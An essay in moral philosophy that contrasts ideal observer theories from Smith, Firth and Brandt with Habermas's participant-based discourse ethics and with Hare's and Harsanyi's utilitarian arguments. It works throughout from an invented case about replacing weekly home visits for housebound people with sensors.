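# Ideal observer or impartial participant: two standards for moral judgment and the problem of knowing other people's lives from outside

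## What the dispute is about

Moral philosophers use the phrase "moral point of view" for the standpoint from which a person can judge moral questions impartially. They disagree about where that standpoint is. Some place it outside the situation, with an ideal observer, an imagined judge who is informed and impartial and whose reactions determine or reveal what is right. Others place it among the people whom a decision affects. The best-known theory of this kind is discourse ethics, which the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas set out from 1983 onwards. It holds that a rule is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in argument. Such a participant must also be impartial, which means testing the rule from everyone's perspective, including their own.

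The two standards give the same verdict in easy cases, so here is a harder, invented one. A health service sends a care worker once a week to each of 100 housebound people. The worker takes their blood pressure, checks their tablets and fills in a form. The service is thinking of replacing the visits with sensors and a phone call, and spending the savings on treatment for 20 other people who now go without. The change looks better on the service's recorded figures, because the sensors detect a fall on the day it happens, which a weekly visitor usually cannot do, and the 20 would gain a good deal.

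But the 100 rely on parts of the visit that the form doesn't record. One woman gets properly dressed on Tuesdays because somebody is coming. A man who has been helped by other people for years makes the visitor a cup of tea, and for those ten minutes he is the host. The visitor sees unopened post on the mat and stays a little longer without saying why. If someone from the service asked these people what the visit was for, they would say it was for their blood pressure.

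The change may still be right, because treatment for 20 people is important and may well outweigh the tea. The dispute is over who can judge the matter fairly.

One answer is that the judge should be an outsider who knows everything relevant. The 100 and the 20 have opposing stakes in the outcome, and the manager has a budget to meet. A judge with no stake would be free of these pressures and, if she really knew everything relevant, would also know about the tea. The other answer is that the people affected should judge, arguing as equals. They know what it is like to receive the visit and the treatment, and anyone who discounts their needs has to say so to their faces. In return, the man with the tea has to ask whether he could give someone waiting for treatment a good reason to keep the visits.

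Both answers need a stronger sense of "impartial" than the word has by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) gives the philosopher Bernard Gert's definition, on which a person is impartial in some respect, towards some group, if their actions in that respect are not influenced by which members of the group benefit or suffer. A parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom meets this definition, even if the parent has already promised it to one of them. If the health service drew lots between the 100 and the 20, it would also be impartial in Gert's sense, but hardly anyone would say that it had judged the matter fairly.

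People usually want the moral point of view to show equal concern for everyone's good. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described this as the "point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe", from which one individual's good matters no more than another's. Thomas Nagel accepts that people can take up that view in imagination, but asks whether it should dominate their practical reasoning, given that they also have their own lives to lead. His question bears on both standards, because a participant has a life of her own at stake and an ideal observer does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also cautions against assuming that there is only one impartial point of view, or only one moral one.

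It also matters what is being judged. The philosopher Brad Hooker distinguishes between applying a rule impartially, using impartial benevolence as a direct guide to each decision, and assessing the rules themselves impartially. A rule that parents should look after their own children is partial in content, but it could pass an impartial assessment. Discourse ethics is about rules, while ideal observer theories usually cover single acts as well. The home-visits plan is a standing policy, so both standards apply to it.

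### Three distinctions

The observer's perspective differs from the participant's in how the person judging is related to the parties. The difference is not one of warmth or knowledge, since an observer can know a great deal about how other people feel, and some theories require her to. Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century moral philosopher and economist, wrote that when my interests conflict with yours I must view both "with the eyes of a third person who has no particular connection with either". The observer watches the exchange and reaches a verdict, while a participant gives reasons to the others and has to respond to their replies. Habermas (1998) argues in *Communicative Ethics*, an extract from his book *The Inclusion of the Other*, that a proper test of a norm compels each participant to "adopt the perspective of all others" in a discussion that includes everyone concerned. If a participant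 in the home-visits case says that a cup of tea is a small thing, the man who makes it can reply. He has no chance to tell an observer that she has misunderstood it, though she may have judged its importance correctly.

Habermas accepted the observer's perspective for some purposes. He also used the terms "participant" and "observer" in his social theory, where he treated markets and bureaucracies as systems that coordinate people through money and power, largely without their intending the result. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory*, part of his *Theory of Communicative Action*, he explained that to describe society in this way, the theorist makes "a shift from the perspective of a participant to that of an observer". The health service's figures on falls and costs are knowledge of this sort, and the service would be foolish to ignore them. The disagreement is about whether a judge can stay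 in that perspective when deciding what people owe one another.

A separate distinction is between standards that make an act right and standards that only detect that it is right. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, discusses theories of the first sort, on which an action is right because an ideal observer would approve of it. If the observer only detects rightness, as a thermometer registers a temperature the room already has, then something else makes it right to end the visits or to keep them (the total of well-being, perhaps), and we would want to know what that is. The observer is also dispensable if there is another way to find out what is right. If her approval makes the act right, she cannot be mistaken about it, so a great deal depends on how the theory describes her. Similarly, participants' agreement might make a rule valid, or it might only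 be good evidence that the rule was already fair.

Neither version is a procedure for making moral decisions. Kawall stresses this in reply to critics who complain that nobody can think like an all-knowing being. He cites Cynthia Stark's remark that Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer theory is the best known, never recommends that people try to imitate the observer when reasoning about a particular case. Marilyn Friedman had argued that people need conversation with others to discover their own biases, and Margaret Urban Walker had pointed to the skills of the good friend, the counsellor and the anthropologist. Kawall answers that if these methods work, a believer in the ideal observer ought to use them.

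This seems right. A health service that accepted the ideal observer standard could still spend months talking to the 100 and the 20, because that might be the best way to estimate what the observer would approve. Both sides can therefore favour consultation, but they disagree about its purpose. On the observer standard, what people say is evidence about a verdict that does not depend on their having said it. On the participant standard, at least in its stronger forms, a verdict is not fully justified until someone has defended it to the people concerned.

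Participation can be actual, where the people affected argue the matter out, or hypothetical, where someone works out what they would say in such a discussion without holding it. Habermas's wording leaves some room for the hypothetical kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes his 1983 principle, on which valid norms are those that "meet (or could meet)" with the approval of all as participants in a practical discourse, his term for argument about whether a norm is justified. But he wanted a moral test that people carry out together, and he criticised Kant's because each person can carry it out alone, by asking whether everyone could follow their maxim as a universal law.

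Complete participation is rarely possible. When the health service decides, it may not know who the 20 will be, and some of the 100 may be too ill or confused to take part, so someone will have to speak for them. Habermas allowed for this, but his critics have replied that a few people imagining the views of many absent ones are doing much the same thing as a single judge imagining them all. A planner who asks what the 120 would agree to, without consulting them, is using the participant standard in name, but she may work in exactly the same way as a planner who asks what an ideal observer would approve.

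### What people know without saying it

The "lifeworld" is Habermas's term for the shared background of meanings, habits and skills that people rely on in everyday life. In his example, which the philosopher Peter Levine retells, an older worker on a building site sends a younger, newly arrived man to fetch some beer and tells him to be back in a few minutes. The order makes sense only if both men assume, without saying so, that a break is coming, that there is a shop within walking distance, that beer is what one drinks at this hour, and that the newest man runs the errands. One of these assumptions might come up if something went wrong, for instance if the young man answered that he did not drink or that the shop was shut, but the others would remain unspoken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of Habermas, this background helps people understand each other because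 it is "always already" familiar to them, and they cannot set it out in front of themselves as they would an ordinary object.

Lifeworld knowledge, the mostly unspoken knowledge that people have through living in a lifeworld, is a difficulty for any standard that works from stated information. The service's file on the home visits holds what the visitors wrote down and what the 100 said when asked. The tea is in neither. A longer questionnaire would mostly collect more of the things that people can already list. Nor do the gaps fall evenly. The 20 treatments have a name, a cost and an expected benefit, so most of what the change would bring is on paper, while part of what it would take away is not. A careful and unbiased reader of the file would then tend to favour the change more than the facts warrant. (The 20 have unspoken knowledge as well, about what it is like to wait, so the error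 could be smaller than it looks from the side of the 100.)

The ideal observer, as her defenders define her, does not have this problem, because she knows all the relevant facts, whether or not anyone has stated them. But nobody at the health service is an ideal observer. Whoever applies the standard there has to estimate her reaction from the file, and the estimate will not reflect any relevant facts the file leaves out.

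The participant standard starts with an advantage because the people who have the knowledge take part in the discussion, but they may not voice it. Participants can only consider reasons that somebody states, and a man who has never thought of making tea as a need will not present it as one. Habermas proposed a rule for such discussions that allows everyone to express their attitudes, desires and needs. This rule protects the man from being silenced, but it doesn't address needs he hasn't recognized. The threat of losing the visits, or a remark by another person on the list, might bring the need to mind.

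### Where the contrast comes from

The observer's side is the older one. In 1751 David Hume noticed that when I call a man my enemy I speak from my own situation, but when I call him vicious I expect my audience to agree, so I must choose a point of view that I share with them. Smith's *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) gave a prominent role to an impartial spectator, a judge whom each of us imagines by drawing on our experience of judging and being judged. Scholars still disagree about whether either man held an ideal observer theory in the modern sense, though Kawall calls them clear precursors. The modern version dates from Firth's 1952 paper, *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, which analysed moral statements as statements about how an ideal observer would react.

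The participant's side grew out of politics as much as moral theory. Habermas, born in 1929, came of age in the years after the Nazi defeat. His first major book, in 1962, described the salons and discussion societies of the eighteenth century and drew from them an ideal of open debate among equals. By the end of the 1960s he was attacking technocracy, or government by scientific experts and officials, because he thought it turned questions about how to live into technical problems and so took them away from the public. A service that settled the home-visits question on its recorded figures alone would fit that description fairly well. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* quotes his statement in *Theory and Practice* (1973) that "in Enlightenment there are only participants", which already contains his later position.

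Habermas applied the idea to morality in his essays on discourse ethics of the 1980s. He explicitly rejected the neutral observer in a later collection, published in German in 1991 and in English, as *Justification and Application*, in 1993. He died on 14 March 2026 in Starnberg, near Munich, at the age of 96. He was born with a cleft palate, needed repeated operations as a child and struggled to make himself understood (Moulson 2026, *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, Associated Press). He connected that experience with his sense of how much people depend on spoken language.

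## The ideal observer in Smith, Firth and Brandt

The observer standard starts from the common practice of discounting a judgment once we learn how someone arrived at it. We trust the manager who wants to end the home visits less if he will get a bonus from the savings, if he has misread the figures, or if last year he opposed the same change in another town because old people need company. We can tell that he was biased, ignorant or inconsistent without first deciding whether the visits should end. Defenders of the ideal observer turn this practice into a definition, on which a correct judgment is simply one free of everything that would make us discount it.

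The idea of an ideal observer appeals especially to people who doubt that there are moral facts independent of anyone's responses. They want morality to rest on human reactions, but if any reaction would do, nobody could be mistaken. Ben-Moshe explains in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that adding conditions solves this problem, because a person or a whole society is then mistaken when their reaction differs from the one they would have under the right conditions. Those conditions cannot include getting the right answer, since the theory would then be circular. Smith, Firth and Brandt each proposed different conditions.

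### How Smith's spectator forms

Smith began with what he called sympathy and we would call empathy. I see someone in a difficult situation, imagine being in it, and feel some version of what I take them to feel. I then compare the two feelings, and approve of the other person's if they agree or disapprove if they don't. Suppose the care worker arrives ten minutes late and the daughter of one of the 100 is furious. A neighbour imagines the wait and feels mildly irritated. On Smith's account, the neighbour disapproves because she notices how far the daughter's fury exceeds her own irritation.

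So far this is psychology, and the neighbour may simply dislike the daughter. But other people also judge us, and we learn to see our own conduct as they see it. They share our feelings less strongly than we feel them, so a person who often takes up their point of view tends to become more impartial. The daughter calms down a little when she sees herself through the neighbour's eyes.

But real spectators are often ill-informed or have a stake in the matter. This troubles us because, Smith thought, we want to deserve praise as well as receive it, and we dread being blameworthy as well as being blamed. A care worker who filled in her forms from memory in the car will not much enjoy her manager's praise for their thoroughness. She therefore imagines how a fair and well-informed bystander would see her. This bystander is the impartial spectator, whom Smith identified with conscience. To the spectator,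 she is one person among many and no better than the rest.

Smith described two ways of imagining another person's situation. Early in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* he has me imagine how I would feel in your place, and in the last part of the book he has me imagine how you would feel in it. Ben-Moshe argues that the second way develops fully only when a person has reached the impartial spectator's standpoint, which would explain why Smith left it so late. The difference is large in the home-visits case. A manager of forty who pictures himself housebound, with a stranger calling every Tuesday to take his blood pressure, may well conclude that he would hate the visits and much prefer the sensors, but he has imagined his own life with bad legs. To imagine being the man who makes the tea, he would have to know about that man's years of depending on other people and having one guest a week,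 and take them on as his own.

The spectator can also feel something that the affected person does not. Smith observed that we often resent an injustice on behalf of a victim who doesn't resent it. This could help when people know something they have never put into words. A woman might sincerely tell the service that the visits are for her blood pressure, and a spectator might still mind their loss on her behalf. But he might also mind things that she is right not to mind, and the only safeguard in Smith's account is to know her better.

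### Firth's definition

In Firth's analysis, "x is P", where P is a moral term such as "right", means that any ideal observer would react to x in a certain way under certain conditions. For "right", the reaction would be some form of approval. Firth wanted the analysis to be "absolutist", which *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell 2018) explains as containing no words like "I" or "my", whose reference changes with the speaker. If the manager says ending the visits is right and the daughter denies it, they are making incompatible claims about the same observers, so at most one of them is correct.

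Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. She knows what is in the service's file and also what is missing from it, including the tea, the unopened post, who the 20 will be and how their treatments will turn out. She is not told whether ending the visits is right or wrong, because her reaction is supposed to explain what it means for an act to be right or wrong.

She is also omnipercipient, Firth's word for extraordinary powers of imagination. She can picture all the facts, and the consequences of every possible act, as vividly as if she were perceiving them. Firth's reason was that moralists have often blamed crimes on a lack of imagination, and that we might treat strangers more like brothers if we could imagine their joys and sorrows as clearly. Omniscience tells her that a man makes tea for his visitor, and omnipercipience lets her see him do it. Campbell points out that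 picturing an event is different from imagining what it is like for the person who goes through it, and doubts that the first matters much to moral understanding. For the tea, it is certainly the second that counts. (Whether one mind could do this for 120 lives is a separate problem.)

Two more traits keep her impartial. She is disinterested, so she gains nothing from the budget or the treatment, and dispassionate, so she has not grown fond of the man with the tea or come to dislike the manager. She is also consistent. If she approves of ending the visits here, she will not disapprove of an identical plan in the next town.

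In all other respects, Firth's observer is normal. The theory needs this condition because a mind with all the facts and no favourites might be completely indifferent to the tea. Campbell makes a similar point about imagination, which would only help a vindictive observer hurt people more effectively. Ordinary humans who vividly imagine other people's lives often come to care about them, but this isn't logically necessary. If Firth's observer minds about the tea, it is because she reacts as a human being would, apart from her special powers.

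Firth chose the traits by considering what makes someone a better moral judge. He left out love and compassion, for reasons that Campbell quotes. Firth accepted that these virtues may make someone a better person, but he was not inclined to think that they necessarily make her a better judge. Their value to a judge seemed to him to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which he had already listed. We can also describe each trait on his list without moral terms, so the definition isn't circular. For example, we can establish that someone is ignorant of the waiting list, or has money at stake, before we know what ought to happen.

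It avoids the circle, but people's views about who judges well may favor some verdicts over others. Someone who believes that compassion helps us see how great people's needs are would add it to the list, and the resulting observer might judge the 100 differently. Campbell's own observer is properly informed, rational and benevolent, with the simplest psychology that allows those traits. He defines benevolence as an impartial concern for the welfare of conscious creatures, and since this observer cares about people from the start, he thinks she doesn't need extraordinary imagination. Benevolence thus fills the gap that Firth filled with the word "normal". But Campbell has to defend the view that welfare is what matters before any observer reacts, and he does so at length. Kawall sketches an observer who is omniscient and virtuous, and accepts that this would require an independent account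 of the virtues.

### Brandt and the relevant facts

Richard Brandt used the same idea for a different purpose. According to Ben-Moshe, the "qualified attitude method" in Brandt's *Ethical Theory* (1959) was mainly a standard for whether moral judgments are correct, whereas Firth was analysing what they mean. On Firth's view, a manager who calls the plan right is talking about ideal observers, even if he has never heard of them. Brandt could let "right" keep its ordinary meaning and test the manager's judgment against the attitude of someone who meets the conditions.

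Brandt also thought the observer didn't need to know everything. Firth had made her omniscient because he saw no way to define "relevant" facts. He argued that to call a fact irrelevant is to say that an ideal observer would react the same way without it, so defining the observer by her knowledge of relevant facts would be circular. In 1955 Brandt suggested a way out, which Campbell sets out in detail. Brandt starts with someone who is disinterested, dispassionate and otherwise normal, and leaves her knowledge unspecified. The relevant facts are those that would change her reaction if she became vividly aware of them, and she is ideal enough once she has that awareness.

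Firth replied with a story about an engaged couple. An observer knows that a man and a woman are not married, but not that they are engaged. The observer then learns that the man has married someone else and has no particular reaction. On Brandt's test the marriage is therefore irrelevant, although the man has broken a promise. The home visits raise a similar problem. If the observer learns that the worker stays longer at some houses than at others, it may look like poor timekeeping until she also learns about the unopened post. Facts often matter only in combination, and the observer may lack one that everyone involved takes for granted.

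Campbell repairs the test by removing the observer's knowledge of the facts in every possible order. He counts a fact as relevant if removing it changes the observer's reaction in at least one ordering. Suppose a husband gives his wife lilies, which make her smile because they show that he cares, and make her laugh because they remind her of a funny occasion. Either fact alone would be enough for an observer to want him to give them. If the observer forgets the smile first, she still wants him to give the lilies until she forgets the laugh as well, so only the laugh seems relevant. If she forgets the laugh first, her reaction changes only when she forgets the smile, so Campbell counts both facts as relevant.

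The full procedure is enormous because Campbell orders the subsets of the facts as well as the single facts. For n facts there are 2ⁿ subsets and (2ⁿ)! orderings, so two facts give 24 orderings and three give 40,320. He doesn't expect anyone to carry out the procedure. He only wants to show that "relevant" can be defined without circularity, and he seems to succeed. The test probably counts too many facts as relevant, because a misleading detail qualifies if it would ever sway a half-informed observer, but extra true facts should do no harm to a judge who has all the others. However, the test can't help the health service find the tea, because the service would need to have the tea on its list already to run even a small part of it.

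### If ideal observers disagree

Firth's formula refers to "any" ideal observer, but two such observers might react differently. The traits Firth requires determine what an observer knows and remove her biases, but she is otherwise a normal person, and normal people differ in temperament and upbringing. Two observers could know everything about the 100 and the 20, have no stake in the outcome, and still differ in how much they minded the loss of the visits.

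Under the formula, ending the visits is right if every ideal observer would approve of it, and wrong if every ideal observer would disapprove. If some would approve and others disapprove, the claim that it is right and the claim that it is wrong are both false. The theory then yields no verdict, but it does not contradict itself or make the plan right for one person and wrong for another. Thomas Carson, a later defender of the approach whom Ben-Moshe quotes, concluded from this that if ideal observers would agree on only some moral issues, there is an objectively correct view on those issues and not on the others.

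How much disagreement among ideal observers matters depends on which questions they disagree about. If they all condemn torture but split over home visits, the theory fails in the kind of case where a health service would want help. Its defender could reply that some questions have no single right answer, and that a theory should not supply one. She could also add further traits until the observers agree, but she would have to show that each new trait makes someone a better judge, because adding a trait only to produce agreement would mean choosing the verdict in advance.

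Disagreement among real people is easier for Firth to explain. Theories that tie moral statements to somebody's state of mind often have trouble with it, because if "right" meant "I approve of it", the manager and the daughter could both be telling the truth and would not really disagree. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) argues that Firth's theory avoids this problem because it is absolute as well as being about how an observer is disposed to react. This looks correct as far as it goes, since the manager and the daughter do contradict each other, though both may be wrong if the ideal observers are split.

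### Knowing what she would think

An ideal observer who knows everything is of little use if nobody can tell what she would approve of. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord presents this worry as one that shaped Hume's theory, not as an objection of his own. We cannot take up the ideal observer's position or even anticipate her reactions, because they would depend on subtle and distant effects that nobody can trace. Two people who honestly tried to work out what she would approve of would end up disagreeing just as they had before. Linda Zagzebski adds that a person can become impartial by effort alone, but that it is much harder to imagine being omniscient, let alone how one would then react.

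Kawall replies that we can predict how a being will react without sharing its point of view, just as people can predict what a bat will do without having echolocation. Our predictions only need to be reliable, and he thinks that in ordinary cases they are, since we can be confident that an ideal observer would react badly to torture. Nobody has given a reason to think that the observer's opinion of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though in theory it might. He also cites the conduct of admirable people. Dorothy Day, who co-founded the Catholic Worker movement and in 1933 set up a house in New York for the homeless, took the suffering of the poor seriously and showed no interest in the motion of distant comets. It would be strange if more knowledge had reversed her priorities.

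Kawall also separates what is right from what a person is justified in doing with the information available. If the health service had made every reasonable effort to understand the visits and still missed the tea, its decision might be wrong, but nobody should blame the people who made it.

Kawall's reply works better for torture than for home visits. Zoologists can predict bats because they have watched a great many of them, but nobody has watched an ideal observer, so we have no record to check our predictions against. We have to assume that she would react much as decent and well-informed people do, which is plausible when further information would make little difference. In the home-visits case, the difficulty is that we lack information, and Kawall concedes that we may not know her reaction when crucial facts are out of reach. He stresses how closely Day, his chosen example, knew the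 working poor and the unemployed, so she was a good guide partly because she had spent so much time among the people concerned.

Ben-Moshe prefers a lower standard. Firth called his account of the ideal observer a partial description of God, and Ben-Moshe objects that this observer is so remote that it is unclear why her reactions should bind or motivate us. Smith gave the impartial spectator only sufficient knowledge, impartiality and sympathy. How much knowledge is sufficient depends on the case, and a wise person gets closer to the standard by correcting mistakes over a lifetime. Ben-Moshe admits that a complicated political decision may still require more information than any human could handle. A plan that affects 120 people and a budget might be such a decision. Even so, the manager can see some of what separates him from this more modest spectator, such as not having visited the houses,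 which he could still do.

### Whether the spectator repeats local convention

A judge whom people build from their own experience may share the faults of their society. The Smith scholar T. D. Campbell (not the Campbell who defends benevolence) read the impartial spectator as the normal reaction of a member of some group or society watching other people's conduct. If the spectator is only that, a slaveholder's spectator will be fair between slaveholders but will not object to slavery. In a health service where everyone thinks in terms of falls and costs, a manager's spectator may weigh them with perfect fairness and overlook the tea for the same reason his colleagues do.

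Some of Smith's text supports this reading. He thought that the politeness admired in Russia would seem rude at the French court, and that a nation's manners usually suit its situation. But he also condemned the infanticide that ancient Greek custom had made respectable, and in an early edition he called the spectator "the representative of mankind".

Ben-Moshe reconciles the two by describing two stages. People first form a spectator who corrects for ignorance and self-interest within their society, and later one who can judge the society itself. The later spectator limits local standards by requiring them to take account of everyone's interests and point of view. It doesn't replace them, because someone who set them all aside would have no standards to judge by. Manners can still vary, but slavery is ruled out because "everyone" now means every person, including the enslaved.

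Ben-Moshe also explains how a slaveholder might get from one stage to the other. He learns more about the people he has enslaved and imagines himself in their situation. This begins to change what his conscience counts as fair, which makes it easier to imagine being one of them. Eventually he sees their interests as equal to his own. Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In an essay of 1788, Newton contradicted people who said African women had no finer feelings. He had lived among Africans, talked with them, and slept in their towns behind a door that was only a mat, which he would not have dared in London. He also asked English mothers to think of their own babies when they read of a crewman who threw a slave's crying infant into the sea.

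Newton's case shows that someone can start inside a cruel convention and come to condemn it, though Ben-Moshe allows that Newton's religious conversion may explain part of the change. Whether the case answers the objection is less clear. Ben-Moshe assumes only that slaveholders already accept impartiality among themselves, and relies on knowledge and sympathy to extend it to the people they enslave. This is a plausible account of how people change their minds, but a slaveholder who never feels that sympathy can apply his own standard consistently, and we can call him mistaken only if we already accept the wider one. Newton's knowledge, like Day's, also came from firsthand experience, and a captain who had stayed in his cabin and tried to imagine a fair-minded bystander would probably have imagined another Englishman.

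### Real outsiders

The unidealized spectator who causes this trouble could also be an advantage. Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, argues that Smith's impartial spectator is usually a real, ordinary person watching a dispute in which she has no stake and no friends. We have to imagine a spectator only when we judge ourselves or people close to us. Frazer thinks philosophers have concentrated on that harder case and overlooked how often real bystanders are available.

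Frazer calls the bystander's position natural impartiality because she has no reason to favour anyone. A person with a stake can manage only artificial impartiality, by imagining a viewpoint that isn't her own. The best-known device for this is John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Frazer accepts that participants often care about other people and about fairness, but they are most impartial when their interests hardly conflict, which is when impartiality is least necessary. A bystander can stay impartial however fierce the conflict becomes. Institutions can also improve on her position, for example by putting musicians behind a curtain at auditions or hiding an author's name from a journal's reviewers. Such methods can't stop the man with the tea from knowing that he is one of the 100.

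Frazer claims that the natural impartiality of outsiders is sometimes good enough. He grants that they may take a liking to one side, and that a party to the dispute has an incentive to present an ally as neutral. But even where natural impartiality falls short, he argues, a real spectator is easier to consult or imitate than Firth's ideal observer. He notes that hardly anyone has drawn concrete moral or political conclusions from Firth's theory, while political philosophers have worked on Rawls's for decades.

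The economist Amartya Sen drew on Smith for a related idea, "open impartiality". People who live under the same arrangements may share a bias that none of them notices, however fairly they treat one another, so they need to hear from people outside the group. Marilyn Friedman's examples of such biases, which Kawall quotes, include hostility towards the aged and the disabled. In the home-visits case, the manager, the 20 and even some of the 100 might all assume that a housebound person's social life is over and that only their blood pressure still needs attention. They could discuss the plan courteously and at length without questioning that assumption, while someone from a place where housebound people receive guests every day might soon question it.

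Frazer thinks Sen makes too much of the spectator as a device for scrutiny and discussion and too little of the actual people who occupy the position. The two ideas also require different things of an outsider. To expose a shared assumption, an outsider has to look closely at how people live and find something odd in it. Frazer's bystander is impartial largely because she stands far enough away for the parties to look alike, and from that distance she may miss details such as the tea. A curtain works well at an audition because the judges need only the sound, but it would hide much of what an observer needs to see to learn what a visit is for.

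Some evidence from another field suggests that consulting a real person works better than imagining. Frazer cites a 2009 experiment by Dan Gilbert and colleagues in which undergraduates predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date. They did better when they knew how an acquaintance had felt after dating the same person than when they had an extensive personal profile. Frazer suggests that fair judgment might benefit in the same way, but says he knows of no study that has tested this. The acquaintance, however, knew what the date was like from having been on it, not from watching as a detached spectator. In the home-visits case, the 100 are in her position.

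## Taking every person's place and adding up: Hare and Harsanyi

The philosopher R. M. Hare and the economist John Harsanyi each described a judge who takes the place of every affected person in turn, with that person's tastes and feelings, and combines what she would want in each place into one verdict. Smith's spectator and Firth's observer also imagine other people's lives, but they then react to what they find, while this judge adds no reaction of her own. Both men concluded that she would be a utilitarian and favour whatever most satisfies people's preferences in total.

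Suppose each of the 100 people would lose 2 units if the home visits ended, and each of the other 20 would gain 12 from treatment. The losses come to 200 and the gains to 240, so a judge who adds them up would end the visits. Hare and Harsanyi tried to show why she should decide by adding up gains and losses.

### Hare's archangel

Hare called his judge the archangel, a being with "superhuman powers of thought, superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The archangel doesn't rely on moral intuitions. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981) in the London Review of Books, explains that the archangel's rules come entirely from the logic of moral words, which Hare thought we could discover by studying ordinary usage. Hare believed that utilitarianism was the only moral position this logic could justify.

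Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, sets out Hare's argument. If I say that I ought to do something, I prescribe it for every situation exactly like this one, including those in which I am the person affected. So a manager who says the service ought to end the visits also prescribes this for the case in which he is the man with the tea. He has to imagine having that man's body, history and desires as well as his circumstances. Hare then claimed that if the manager fully knows what he would want in that position, he now has an equally strong preference about what should happen to him there. Allan Gibbard named this principle Conditional Reflection.

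After doing this for everyone, the manager has all 120 preferences himself and can weigh them as he would his own conflicting wishes. Hare's example is a driver who wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. If the bicycle were his own, he would move it whenever parking mattered more to him than the trouble of moving it. Hare thought the driver should reason the same way about a stranger's bicycle because, once he fully knows the stranger's preference, "both the conflicting preferences are mine".

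### Does knowing a preference mean sharing it?

Hare thought Conditional Reflection was true because of what "I" means. He argued that to call someone "I" is already to care about satisfying that person's preferences. This is plausible for simple suffering. If we told the manager that he would wake up tomorrow housebound and dreading a week without visitors, and he said he didn't mind, we would suspect that he hadn't fully understood.

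Rabinowicz uses a sadist as a counterexample. I know that I would want to cause pain if I were a sadist, but knowing this doesn't make me want to cause pain even in the case where I am one. He concludes that the principle needs qualifying, and that it may be a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about the word "I".

The qualification creates a difficulty for the home visits. One of the 100 might want very little for herself because she has spent years trying not to be a nuisance. A manager who identifies with her completely will want equally little for her. If he decides instead that years of dependence have distorted her preference, he is judging it by his own standard, which he was not supposed to use.

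### From many preferences to one verdict

G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pointed out in the 1980s that the argument has a gap even if identification works. When my own wishes conflict, they are about the same situation. But the manager wants the visits to end in the actual situation and to continue in an imaginary one where he is the man with the tea. Ending them in the actual situation satisfies the first wish without frustrating the second, so he doesn't have to weigh one against the other.

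Hare's own solution was to extend one preference to all the situations and see whether any opposing preference outweighs it. With two people this gives the utilitarian answer, because the stronger preference wins. With more people it fails, because it compares the extended preference with each opposing preference separately instead of adding the opposing ones together. A preference of strength 12 for the treatment would outweigh a thousand preferences of strength 2 for the visits, even though those total 2,000.

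Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed a different repair. The judge looks for a single preference for every situation that departs as little as possible from the ones she has acquired. In Rabinowicz's example, he wants to cycle to work with strength 4, while two students waiting for him would rather he drove, with strengths 3 and 2. He must replace the list (+4, −3, −2) with three equal numbers. If he measures the departure by Euclidean distance, the closest such list has the average, −1/3, in each place. Because the average is negative, he should drive, as a utilitarian would tell him to.

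However, if he adds up the plain differences without squaring them, the closest number is the middle one, −2. He would still drive, but the choice of measure decides whether the home visits continue. Squaring gives +0.33, the average of the 120 preferences, so the visits end, whereas plain differences give −2, because most of the people lose 2, so the visits continue. Rabinowicz has no explanation for why squaring should be right. Squaring gives extra weight to large departures from anyone's preference, which looks like a concern for fairness, and he finds it puzzling that the utilitarian answer should depend on that.

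Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap. He thought that when I imagine being you, I picture the actual situation from your side, so your preference and mine do conflict. Rabinowicz replies that I am then imagining someone else, and my concern for myself gives me no reason to adopt that person's preferences. Hare seems to need the man in the armchair to be the manager, so that the manager cares about his preferences, and also to be somebody else, so that the conflict is real. Rabinowicz describes another repair, by Daniel Elstein, that counts every preference as a moral consideration in every situation from the start. This produces the utilitarian sum, but Rabinowicz doesn't know what justifies that starting point.

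### Harsanyi's equal chance

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, say that Mill, Sidgwick and Hare all took adding for granted, and that Harsanyi was the first to give compelling arguments for it. In 1953 he imagined a judge who chooses between social arrangements without knowing who she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. (Rawls's later thought experiment has different rules.) In the home visits case, she has a five in six chance of being someone who loses the visits and a one in six chance of being someone who gets treatment.

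Harsanyi assumed that one policy is morally better than another if this judge would prefer it, and that she follows expected utility theory. This is the standard theory of choice under risk, and it uses a person's choices between gambles to measure how much they value each outcome. Suppose the best outcome for the man with the tea is walking to the shops again, which we score at 100, and the worst is moving into a nursing home, which we score at 0. A doctor offers him an operation that will lead to one or the other. If he would be indifferent between his present life and the operation when its chance of success is 40 per cent, his present life has a utility of 40. If the visits stopped and he would then be indifferent at 38 per cent, losing them would have lowered his utility by 2.

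The judge must also accept each person's preferences. When she imagines being this man, she has to rank outcomes as he does, even if she would hate having visitors herself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this the principle of acceptance. They find nothing like it in Harsanyi's 1953 paper and only a footnote on it in 1955. They credit his 1977 book, *Rational Behavior and Bargaining Equilibrium*, with the first precise statement.

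The formula follows quickly. Each of the n people has a utility u for the policy, and the judge has a chance of 1/n of being each of them. A rational chooser values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results, which gives

W = (1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ).

W is the average utility. If the number of people is fixed, the policy with the highest average also has the highest total. This argument avoids Hare's gap because the judge makes a single choice without knowing who she is.

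Adding up people's utilities requires putting them on the same scale. The man's scores run from 0 to 100 only because we chose those numbers, and a patient on the waiting list has her own scale. The judge must decide how the man's best and worst outcomes compare with the patient's. The principle of acceptance doesn't settle this, since it covers only the order and spacing of outcomes within each life.

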